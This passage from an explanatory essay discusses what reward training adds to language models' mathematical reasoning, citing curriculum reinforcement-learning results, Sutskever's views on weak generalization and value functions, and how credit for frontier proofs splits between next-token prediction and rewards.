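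Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a teacher's worked solutions to reward training. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reward training. Across five models, the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

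About 60 worked solutions per model is very little teaching, but the improvement still cannot be credited to rewards alone. It fits Patel's picture well, because demonstrations made the first successes possible and rewards made them common. It is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' earlier report that a teacher can extend a model's abilities.

In studies published by mid-2026, ordinary reward training on small models mostly made them more likely to solve problems they could already sometimes solve, and different training methods sometimes did more. All of these experiments used problems that people had already solved and compared reward-trained models with the same models before that training, so they do not show whether either kind of training takes a model beyond the best people.

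### How far the learning carries over

The gains from training with rewards can also be narrow. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on one attempt rose by 16 percentage points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only three points on new problems from the same collection.

Sutskever described a similar weakness in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find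 and then create more.

He suspected that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the public tests they want to score well on. This could explain why a model that does very well on difficult tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. His evidence was mostly informal, and he was speaking about the models of 2025.

People often learn without a score from outside. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because they can tell immediately when they are driving badly. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function, which estimates how well a task is going while it is still underway. A model that works through thousands of steps without a value function gets no signal until someone grades the final result. Adding one could let the model learn to avoid an unpromising approach as soon as it recognizes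 the problem. He thinks this would make reward training more efficient, but he considers poor generalization the more basic problem.

If Sutskever is right, learning from consequences can produce superhuman results where developers can provide many problems and reliable scores, without producing equally good judgment elsewhere. This would also weaken the case for relying on experience alone, since human text covers far more subjects than existing reward tasks do.

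### Who gets credit for the frontier results?

The strongest mathematical results of 2026 come from systems that first learned to predict text and then trained on rewards. One example is OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026, which have not yet been independently verified. If the proofs are correct, they are achievements of the system regardless of how it learned. But they are not evidence that next-token prediction alone could have produced them.

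The gains from reward training are not evidence against the importance of prediction. Suppose a program starting from random text would never find a proof, a base model would find it once in a million attempts, and a reward-trained model finds it once in ten. Rewards made the proof 100,000 times as likely, but they could do so only because prediction had made some successes possible. We can't divide the credit into percentages, because each kind of training depends on the other.

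A fairer test of prediction would give the base model the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same proof checker. If it sometimes found a proof that no person had found, prediction would have been enough to generate the proof, although recognizing it would still have required the checker. If it found none, the result would be harder to interpret, because no test that a laboratory could realistically run would distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero.
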